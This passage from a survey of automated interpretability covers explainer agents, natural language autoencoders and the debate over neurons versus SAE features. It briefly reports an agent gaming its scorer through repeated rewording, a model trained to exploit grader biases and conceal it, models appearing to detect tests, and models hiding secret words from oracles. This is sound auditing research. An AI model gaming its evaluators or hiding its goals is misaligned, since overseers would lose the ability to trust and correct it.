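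Amplification includes the indirect paths but can create effects that never occur in normal use. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1.5), where a and b are the activations of two earlier neurons that are normally either 0 or 1. As with denoising, raising a to 1 while b is 0 has no effect. But raising a to 3 gives an output of 1.5, three times the normal maximum, even with b at 0. Testing several strengths within the range seen on real text avoids this false effect, but finding the true effect, an output of 0.5 when a and b are both 1, requires changing both neurons together.

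In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) look for such combinations by training an SAE on the neurons' contributions to the output instead of their activations. Each resulting feature is a set of neurons that affect the output together.

A group of neurons may affect the model's output without carrying the information its description implies. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) selected twelve neurons because setting them to zero had a large effect on the model's answers, larger than setting random neurons to zero. But replacing their activations with values from other questions changed almost nothing. The neurons may supply something the model needs for every question, so it would be wrong to describe them as holding the answer to a particular one.

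## Explainers that run experiments or are trained to explain

In most of the methods described so far, a fixed program chooses the evidence and the explainer writes its description in one pass. A person studying the same neuron would make a guess, write a sentence to test it, look at the activation and revise the guess. Since 2024, researchers have built language-model agents that work this way, choosing and running their own experiments. Others have trained models to translate activations directly into text, which produces a different kind of explanation.

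### Agents that test their own descriptions

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an early example of an explainer that runs experiments, to study vision models. MAIA used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. According to Atkinson and Feucht, it could look up the images that activate a neuron most, generate new images from a prompt, edit an image, ask another copy of GPT-4V to describe images, and log the results for its next step. Editing is especially useful because the agent can change one thing at a time, such as removing a bird from its branch, and see whether the neuron still fires.

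The evaluation compared MAIA with MILAN, the one-pass method from 2022, and with people who had the same tools. For each of the three descriptions of a neuron, GPT-4 wrote seven image prompts that should activate the neuron and seven unrelated ones. Another copy of GPT-4 then used each description to pick the seven prompts most likely to activate the neuron and the seven least likely, out of all 42. A good description leads to high activations on the first group and low ones on the second. Because the pool includes prompts written for the other descriptions, a description that misses something the neuron responds to can score lower.

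MAIA's descriptions were about as good as those of human experts. On synthetic neurons, which have known correct descriptions, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's and slightly preferred them to those written by people. MAIA also picked out neurons that identify a dog's breed regardless of the background, and a classifier that used only these neurons did better on test images than one that used all of them. SAIA, a successor described in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), lets the agent write free-form code and reuse results from earlier experiments.

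*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same loop to SAE features in language models. GPT-5 writes four competing descriptions of a feature from the ten examples that activate it most strongly, then writes a test text for each description and checks the feature's activation. It can then accept each description, reject it, refine it, or keep it and try another text. Neuronpedia described one feature in Qwen3-4B as English negative contractions with "n't". But "won't" and "don't" did not activate the feature, so GPT-5 narrowed the description to the ending of "can't".

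Han and colleagues tested ten features in each of twelve layers across three models. Generative accuracy, which measures how reliably text written from the description activates the feature, averaged 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia's one-pass descriptions. Predictive accuracy on existing text differed less, at 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia. SAGE's larger gain was in generative accuracy, which measures a task that the agent already performs in its loop.

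A similar agent by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, tests each description on 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls. It ranks the competing descriptions on seven measures, and reports the feature as polysemantic if different descriptions do equally well. A refined description came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are less impressive than they look, because up to four refined descriptions, one from each round, competed with one original. A random ranking of five descriptions would put a refined one first 80% of the time.

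*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DAFI, an agent that describes what activates a feature, what the feature promotes and how the two are related. For example, a feature might fire on "cat" and promote "cute". Among features whose input and output DAFI could both describe reliably, 70.7% had different input and output meanings. DAFI scored 91% on input descriptions, compared with 78% for SAGE, and 67% on output descriptions, compared with 28% for TokenChange. Part of this lead is expected, because DAFI can revise its descriptions for up to ten rounds using feedback from the same measures used to score them. DAFI used about 760,000 tokens per feature. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, used 13.3 million and scored slightly higher on inputs but lower on outputs.

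### An agent that only matched the one-pass method

A less favourable result comes from a 2026 comparison by Parkhamchuk and Payne between an agent and Delphi, the open-source one-pass pipeline. They first checked Delphi's descriptions of 50 features in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B by hand and judged 19 of them inadequate:

- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the inputs of a feature that is better described by its effect on the output.
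- Two were wrong. One gave "short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u".
- Three were hard to use. One took 89 words to list days and times when "temporal information in formal event announcements" would have been enough.

They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 tools to address these faults. It could sample examples from the whole activation range, see which tokens a feature promotes, steer the model, write sentences meant to disprove its own description, and score each draft. Human interpretability researchers described the same features using Neuronpedia and could also test prompts and steer. The table gives average scores in percent for 27 features. The overall average includes the embedding score.

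| Descriptions by | Detection | Fuzzing | Overall average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 81.6 | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 67.6 | 1 |

Parkhamchuk and Payne interpret this as weak evidence that further investigation cannot raise the score much, because many SAE features may have no clean short description. In support of this, the best description averaged 92% for features that fire mostly on a single token, but only 77% for those whose activation is spread most widely.

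Judging by the human scores, the scoring also appears to be at fault. For one feature, Delphi's description was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's description also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. A correct addition should not lower the score by 38 points unless the judge misapplied the longer description. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring description beat both the agent and Delphi, so neither had reached the highest score possible.

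The agent had also learned to write descriptions that suited the judge. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, its descriptions became more like Delphi's. In one run it reworded a description 45 times to gain 2%. It rarely used steering, since detection and fuzzing do not reward a description of the output. The tie therefore does not show whether experiments lead to descriptions that are more useful to people.

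### Agents that analyse circuits

Agents can also work out what each part of a circuit does, a step that circuit-finding programs leave to people. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of circuits from six published analyses. For each component, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses, ran experiments such as activation patching, and revised its hypotheses, using 14 tool calls on average. Claude then grouped components with similar roles, and GPT-5 matched the results to the published explanations. The agent's explanations agreed fairly well with the published ones, but so did those from a version of Claude that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one pass.

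Agreement with published work is a flawed test, partly because the published explanation may be incomplete or wrong. For example, one attention head in Pythia-160M was thought to attend to the previous token, but that token received the most attention in only 42% of 150 ordinary texts.

The agent may also know the answer already. Without running any experiments, Claude could list the heads in the "John and Mary" circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, along with their roles. Haklay and colleagues therefore mixed randomly shuffled values into the experimental results for this task. Accuracy hardly changed at moderate noise levels but fell substantially once the shuffled values made up more than 70% of the mixture, so the agent must have relied partly on the results. Its accuracy at moderate noise could have come from memory or from patterns still visible in the results.

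As an alternative, Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. The size of the change serves as a distance between the heads, and each head gets the score

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the heads in its own group and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other group. If a is 0.20 and b is 0.25, the score is 0.2. Across five tasks, the average score was between 0.02 and 0.21 for the experts' groupings, between −0.13 and 0.07 for the agent's, and between −0.28 and −0.18 for random ones. On four of the tasks, groupings with higher scores also agreed better with the published ones. This makes the score useful for choosing between runs of an agent, but it tests only the grouping and not the descriptions.

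### Training a model to put an activation into words

The methods above describe one component, such as a neuron, a feature or an attention head, based on its behaviour across many inputs. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes the whole residual stream at a single token in a text. For "The Colosseum is in", it would describe what the model represents at "in", but wouldn't attribute any of it to a particular neuron.

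Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic. It works as follows:

1. Take the residual-stream vector h at one token, usually about two thirds of the way through the model, and scale it to length 1.
2. Give it to the verbalizer, a copy of the model that receives h in place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages.
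3. Give only this text to the reconstructor, a copy of the model's layers up to the one that h came from. It outputs a vector ĥ.
4. Train both to reduce the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes texts that lead to a smaller error more likely.

The quality of the reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained,

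FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Anthropic's NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward does not require the text to be true, readable or about the model's reasoning. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had prompted to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. This step alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to the style of the summaries. The summaries and the penalty made the text readable, but they may also have biased it. The two copies do not seem to have developed a private code,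 since paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French reduced the FVE only slightly.

### How informative the text is

To measure informativeness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used cases where they knew what the activation should contain, and tested whether a grader could recover it from the NLA's text alone. Scores rose during training, though sometimes only a little, as when the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86% on classification questions. A language model given the original input would probably do well on all of these tests, so they are better for comparing NLAs than for showing that NLAs reveal anything new.

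Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, come closer to testing that. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. The activations apparently contain information that Qwen does not use when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the documents alone, so for questions like these, using a stronger model may be simpler.

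More training does not always help. In the same study, every score rose during the first 100 training steps, but the NLAs then became worse at conveying a book's period and the methods Qwen used on mathematics problems, even though reconstruction kept improving.

Editing the NLA's text provides a causal test. When Opus 4.6 completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the NLA's text at the line break mentions a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, Opus usually gave an even number when asked for an odd one, because the system prompt rewarded even numbers. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steering in the same way made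 Opus give odd numbers more often.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that such edits demonstrate a causal connection but question whether they show that the original activation was a belief about rewards. The added vector may simply act like an extra instruction in the prompt.

### Invented details

NLAs often invent details. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models and found that between 76% and 93% of the claims were contradicted or unsupported by the source text. For a text about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one NLA gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Yet a judge that saw only the NLA's description could pick the text's true continuation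 out of ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. Some of the unsupported claims may therefore be useful predictions of what comes next.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In both studies, the reconstruction reward did not remove the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that broad themes are more reliable than names or quotations, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. They could test this only for claims about the input text, because nobody can check claims about the model's reasoning in the same way.

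Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the reconstructor can detect a false claim. In all 320 comparisons, an NLA's text matched its own activation better than a text written for another activation did. In 35 comparisons with a copy containing one false claim, the NLA's text matched better only 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. The test is rough because it treats the NLA's own text as true, although such texts often contain errors. Still, it suggests that a text can identify an activation well without being accurate in its details.

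Bazzani and Mossing reduced the problem by rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones during the last 50 steps of training. This made checkable claims considerably more accurate, but doing it throughout training made the text vague.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the text conveys only that it points left or right. That is informative, but left and right average to zero, so the text doesn't improve the reconstructor's single best guess and earns no extra reward. Their Flow-NLA also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards text that helps remove the noise. The same text now helps because it rules out up and down. On three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information, and unsupported claims increased less.

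### What NLAs add to an audit

The strongest evidence for NLAs comes from investigations of unexpected behaviour. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's text referred to Russian well before the model switched language, and before any plausible cue in the prompt. Researchers therefore suspected, and then found, training examples whose prompts had been translated but whose answers had not.

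Anthropic also ran a controlled test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known biases in the models that grade its answers, and to hide this. An auditing agent had to find the common motive behind the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without an NLA, even when those agents had other interpretability tools.

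That is a clear improvement, although most audits still failed. The result also depended on the layer. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a relevant feature. Explanations from NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the motive. An auditor who didn't know about the earlier work might have chosen the wrong layer. When agents could search the pretraining data, which included documents about the biases, searching worked well and the NLA did not help.

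NLAs can also suggest that a model suspects it is being tested, even when the model doesn't say so. Their text indicated this on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and on less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using these figures only for comparisons, because they do not measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

NLAs have not helped predict the effect of a change to the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected behaviours and measured what happened when they edited the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated a function's range in 26 of 30 answers when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". An agent then predicted whether such edits would matter, and it did no better with access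 to an NLA, SAE features or an activation oracle than with the transcript alone. The NLA's text usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but it stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about an activation, such as which language the text is in. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) recommends them mainly for complex, open-ended questions, such as why a model backtracked. However, the question itself can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording changed scores by up to ten points. Training an oracle on the model under investigation can also make it less effective. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), oracles trained on models that hid a secret word became unable to report that word, though an oracle trained on the original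 model could.

### When the extra cost pays

Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, so describing an SAE with 131,000 features would cost at least $51,000, compared with about $26 using Delphi. It makes sense to describe every feature in one pass and save the agent for the few that someone plans to steer, use as a detector or base a published claim on. The agent's counterexamples are most valuable for these features, because a description that is too broad could lead to a wrong decision.

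NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs. An NLA writes about 500 tokens per activation, so explaining the activation at every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover much longer transcripts in full.

Averaging activations over a window of tokens reduces computation, but Bazzani and Mossing found that this works only for information that extends across the window, such as a model's representation that it is making up a passage. Averaging dilutes information concentrated at a few tokens. Reusing an NLA on fine-tuned versions of the same model also reduces computation. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this causes little loss in reconstruction if the fine-tuning was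 light. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reused NLAs named a fine-tuned model's secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. The prompts were identical across models with different secrets, so the NLAs could not have taken the word from the text.

The effort of using an explainer is easiest to justify when a model behaves strangely and nobody has a hypothesis to test. Even then, the explainer's output is only a source of hypotheses, which researchers should check against the training data or with interventions. Changing a phrase in the prompt and rerunning the model is an easier and more reliable way to test whether that phrase caused the behaviour.

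## Choosing what to explain: single neurons or learned features

The methods for describing and scoring work on any quantity that has one value at each token, so they apply equally to neurons and to learned features, such as SAE features. After 2023 most researchers chose learned features, because neurons seemed to respond to too many unrelated things to describe. Since late 2025, several groups have argued that the field gave up on neurons too early. The choice affects the amount of work as well as accuracy, since learned features require training and checking a second model.

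### The evidence that favoured learned features

The first large studies found most neurons hard to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata recalls that OpenAI's 2023 project, which he started, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Also in 2023, Bricken and colleagues had a person rate neurons and SAE features from their one-layer model on a rubric with a maximum of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. For SAE features, which the rater judged one range of activation at a time, the median was 12.

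Bills and colleagues also tested whether some other direction in the same layer would be easier to describe than a neuron. Any weighted sum of a layer's neurons,

a = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

has a value at each token, so the explainer can treat it as a virtual neuron. The search starts from random weights and alternates between two steps. In the first, the explainer describes the virtual neuron and a simulator predicts its activations from the description. In the second, the program adjusts the weights so that the virtual neuron's activations correlate better with those predictions. In layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, the resulting directions had an average simulation score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Squaring these gives 52% of the variation in activation against 2%.

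The gap is large, but the search optimized the weights to raise the score. The gap shows that the layer contains directions that are easy to describe. The score does not measure whether later layers use those directions.

SAEs find their directions without looking at descriptions, so their scores are fairer evidence. SAE features do have a different advantage over neurons, a threshold that subtracts a learned constant and sets negative results to zero. This removes much of the noise at low activations. An early comparison, *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, removed the constant and found that the features still did significantly better than neurons or random directions, so the directions themselves must account for part of the lead. With principal component analysis, only about the first 30 of the 2,048 components were highly interpretable, and the rest were not noticeably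 better than neurons.

### What a learned dictionary costs

An SAE only approximates the activations it rewrites. Researchers often report the damage as the share of loss recovered, where loss is the model's average prediction error:

(loss with layer zeroed − loss with SAE) / (loss with layer zeroed − original loss)

Zeroing a layer's activations raises the loss so much that almost any SAE reconstruction looks good by comparison. For example, if the original loss is 2.0, inserting the reconstruction raises it to 2.3, and zeroing the activations raises it to 10, then the share recovered is 7.7/8, or a seemingly near-perfect 96%.

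Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed measuring the damage from inserting an SAE by how much training compute a model would need to reach the resulting loss. By that standard, inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. A circuit made of SAE features needs SAEs at several layers, which may do more damage. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that converting loss to compute is difficult because the right scaling curve is hard to find, and guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway. The estimate is rough and applies to the SAEs of 2024, but it shows why 96% is not reassuring.

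*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* lists further problems with SAEs. The part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct has no interpretation, yet it can affect the behaviour being studied. A feature can also have gaps, so one for words beginning with "s" might not fire on "snake" because a more specific snake feature fires instead. Studying how a model changes during training takes extra computation, since a dictionary learned at one stage may not suit the next. And, as Heap and colleagues found with random networks, features can be easy to describe without reflecting anything the model learned. Neurons at least avoid the reconstruction error, because they are part of the model itself.

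### Counting the neurons in a circuit

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, from Transluce and Stanford, changed the method for finding circuits in two ways and found neuron circuits about as small as those made of SAE features. In earlier comparisons, neuron circuits were much larger. That seemed to confirm that neurons are badly tangled, since even a simple behaviour would then probably involve a great many of them.

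Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". The measure m is the logit of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. They ranked units on 300 pairs of prompts, took the highest-ranked ones as the circuit, and tested it on 40 other pairs by setting everything outside it to its average:

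faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

If the three values of m are 4.6, 1 and 5, faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. They also ablated the circuit, kept the rest of the model, and applied the same formula. They call the result completeness, and it should be close to 0 if the circuit includes everything important.

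The first change was to build circuits from neuron activations instead of the MLP layer's output. Previous studies had treated the output, the 4,096 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream, as the neurons. Each of these numbers mixes contributions from all 14,336 neurons in the layer, and nothing in the architecture makes a concept likely to line up with a single output number. The nonlinear function, by contrast, acts on each neuron separately. The change made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

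The second change was to the ranking. The older method, integrated gradients, estimates a unit's effect by averaging over intermediate activations, and needed ten backward passes through the model here. The replacement, RelP, needs one. It holds parts of the model's nonlinear operations fixed at their values on the current prompt, which makes the rest linear, and computes

score = (activation on this prompt − activation on the paired prompt) × (rate at which m changes with the activation)

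A neuron whose activation goes from 1 on "The parent" to 3 on "The parents", with a rate of 0.2, scores 0.4. Ranking neurons by this score produced a circuit of about 200 neurons with nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. That is a tiny fraction of Llama's 458,752 MLP neurons, especially since the count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two units. The circuit is about as small as those built from features of SAEs trained on the MLP outputs. If anything, the comparison favored the SAEs, because their circuits could include the SAEs' unexplained error as a separate unit.

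This is strong evidence against the belief that neuron circuits must be large, but weaker evidence that neurons are easy to understand, because a neuron in a small circuit for verb agreement can still do several unrelated things on other text. Choosing between two forms of a verb is also among the simplest things a language model does.

### Whether a neuron has one job

In October 2026, in what he calls an informal essay and a working hypothesis, Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with strong positive and strong negative activations has two. He estimated that another 7% or so have two related jobs and that about 2–4% are not yet understood.

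He attributes most of the remaining mixture to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron takes on new roles during training that develop from its original one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might call it polysemantic, although each step follows from the one before. Earlier tools also missed connections. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated roles, but in many of those texts the next word turned out to be "boat".

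The essay also revisits the vision model InceptionV1, the source of much of the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata retrained it with newer architectural features but the same size and training data. He found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, whereas he and his colleagues had previously found almost none. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, without combining unrelated ones. This suggests that a poor architecture can cause polysemanticity, but the result for language models matters more to people who have to interpret an existing model.

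The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job and how weak an activation has to be before it stops counting, as Cammarata acknowledges. A Donald Trump neuron also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people related to him, and the *Titanic* neuron activates weakly for steam engines. Whether these are one job or several makes little difference to a theory of why neurons form, but a description meant to predict activations has to include the hats and the steam engines either way.

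The reaction was mixed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, paraphrases three critics:

- Chris Potts, of Stanford University, regarded the essay as a hunch that left the underlying problems as hard as before.
- Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, put researchers' understanding of how the best models work inside at under 0.01%, and objected that the public would get an unrealistic idea of the field from the essay.
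- Neel Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture.

Hilton's figure and the 90% estimate can both be roughly right, because researchers could know what each neuron responds to and still know little about how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how important these combinations are.

Cammarata also has a commercial interest, since he works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during them.

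Some support from outside the company comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written during a fellowship at Anthropic, which examines what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, because the two topics are unrelated, but it contributes the same thing to the output in both cases, and its automatic description leaves this out. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases.

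That measure is easier to satisfy than a count of everything that activates the neuron. Each neuron always writes along the same line in the residual stream, so its direct effect can vary only in size and sign. The low rate makes neurons attractive for steering, but an explanation of when this neuron fires still has to cover both password cracking and the Gospels.

### Goodfire's measurements

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) followed the essay with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The paper reports three kinds of result.

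**Sparsity.** At each token, they kept the most strongly activated neurons in the chosen experts and set the weakest 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2.0, this would add 0.058 and lower the typical probability of the correct next token by about 6% (e^−0.058 ≈ 0.94). A small share of the neurons therefore accounts for most of the model's performance at any one token. But the selection is different at every token, so the result does not show that each neuron has one meaning. A neuron with five unrelated meanings, each rare, would also be close to zero most of the time. In the toy models of Elhage, Hume and colleagues, rare features made superposition worthwhile.

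**Number of roles.** They then traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activations into "modes" with similar connections. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode with far more causal effect than the others. This tests meaning better than sparsity does because it measures how the model uses the neuron, but someone still has to decide how different two sets of connections must be to count as separate modes.

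**Descriptions.** Agents that could run experiments wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways.

In one test, a judge used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is easy, as it was for Gao's "don't stop" neuron, and precision would be far lower on ordinary text. If the neuron fires in one passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong about 5% of passages of each kind, the neuron would fire in fewer than 2% of the passages where the judge predicts it will.

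Another test resembles the ablation scoring of Bills and colleagues. Removing the neuron damages the model's predictions, and substituting activations simulated from the description repairs some of the damage. On average, the simulations recovered 73% of what could be restored. If at most 80% of the damage could be repaired, for example, an average simulation would repair about 58% of the total. This is the most demanding of the description tests, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues justify this by reporting that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd. By contrast, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* found that in image classifiers the very highest activations accounted for only a small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that weaker ones often came from very different inputs. The two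 results may be compatible, because the top 3% is a much wider range than the handful of images people usually inspect. Even so, the Qwen result may not hold for other models.

Finally, the agents wrote texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This confirms that the descriptions capture what activates the neurons most strongly. However, a description that omits a neuron's second meaning would still pass this test, as it would other tests on synthetic text.

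### Sparsity in other models

The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons each model had to keep per token when the rise in loss was fixed at 2.9%. In dense models, which use all their neurons for every token, the share kept fell with size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. The number kept still rose, because the larger models have many more neurons.

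| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These figures are consistent with the 200-neuron circuits, because choosing between "is" and "are" needs far less of the model than predicting the next token of any text almost as well as the full model does. But they make "sparse" less encouraging, since nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to understand one token. A larger model probably represents more information about each token, though, so a rising count does not mean that its neurons are more entangled.

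inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure is partly a product of what it counts. The Qwen model has a shared expert that runs on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Once it is included, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, although ranking all the neurons together brings the share needed down to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends each expert only certain tokens. An expert that sees only computer code will have neurons that seem to specialise in code. That check has not yet covered Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it is handling.

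### Superposition in one place and not the other

The dispute may have a different answer for each part of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, believes that a typical well-trained model compresses extra features into its residual stream but not into its MLP neurons. She gives four reasons:

1. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. False readings like those in the earlier five-feature example would add up if every layer both read from and computed in overlapping directions.
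2. The residual stream has a much greater need for compression. In Llama 3.1 8B, 458,752 neurons write to a stream of only 4,096 dimensions.
3. The network could correct the errors, but the correction would probably cost more than it gains.
4. VPD, a method that breaks a model's weights into simpler components, found fewer active MLP components than there are neurons. Superposition in the neurons would lead one to expect more.

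The first three are arguments about what training should favour, informed partly by her work on toy models, and the fourth depends on VPD finding the right components. So this is a reasoned expectation more than a result. It also allows for polysemantic neurons, which can arise without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes the same distinction.

If Linsefors is right, neurons are the natural unit for describing what MLP layers compute, but describing the residual stream still requires learned directions. The neuron results above are not evidence against SAEs trained on the residual stream, because it has no neurons of its own.

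The evidence supports starting with neurons for some practical work. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that neurons chosen using their activating texts, descriptions and outputs steered models about as well as trained methods. The neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A classifier is probably the better choice for someone with labelled data, but someone without it can try neurons before training an SAE.

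### A test that would decide between them

The studies above mostly use different models, texts and scores for neurons and for features, which makes their percentages hard to compare. A more decisive experiment would give both the same task in the same MLP layer:

1. Describe every neuron in the layer, and every feature of an SAE trained on the layer's output, using the same explainer and the same total number of words.
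2. Simulate all the activations from the descriptions, weak ones included.
3. Rebuild the layer's output from the simulated values alone. For neurons, this means multiplying each value by the neuron's output weights and adding the results. For the SAE, it means doing the same with the dictionary directions and leaving out the reconstruction error.
4. Run the rest of the model on the rebuilt output and measure the rise in loss.

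Suppose fixing the layer's output at its average raises the loss by 0.20, the rebuilt neurons raise it by 0.08 and the rebuilt features by 0.05. Learned features would then be the better choice for that layer, even with their reconstruction error included. If the last two figures were reversed, there would be little reason to train an SAE there. If they were equal, neurons would be the better choice because they need no second model. Simulating the whole layer at once also tests weak activations fairly, since thousands of errors too small to notice in one neuron could add up to a large one.

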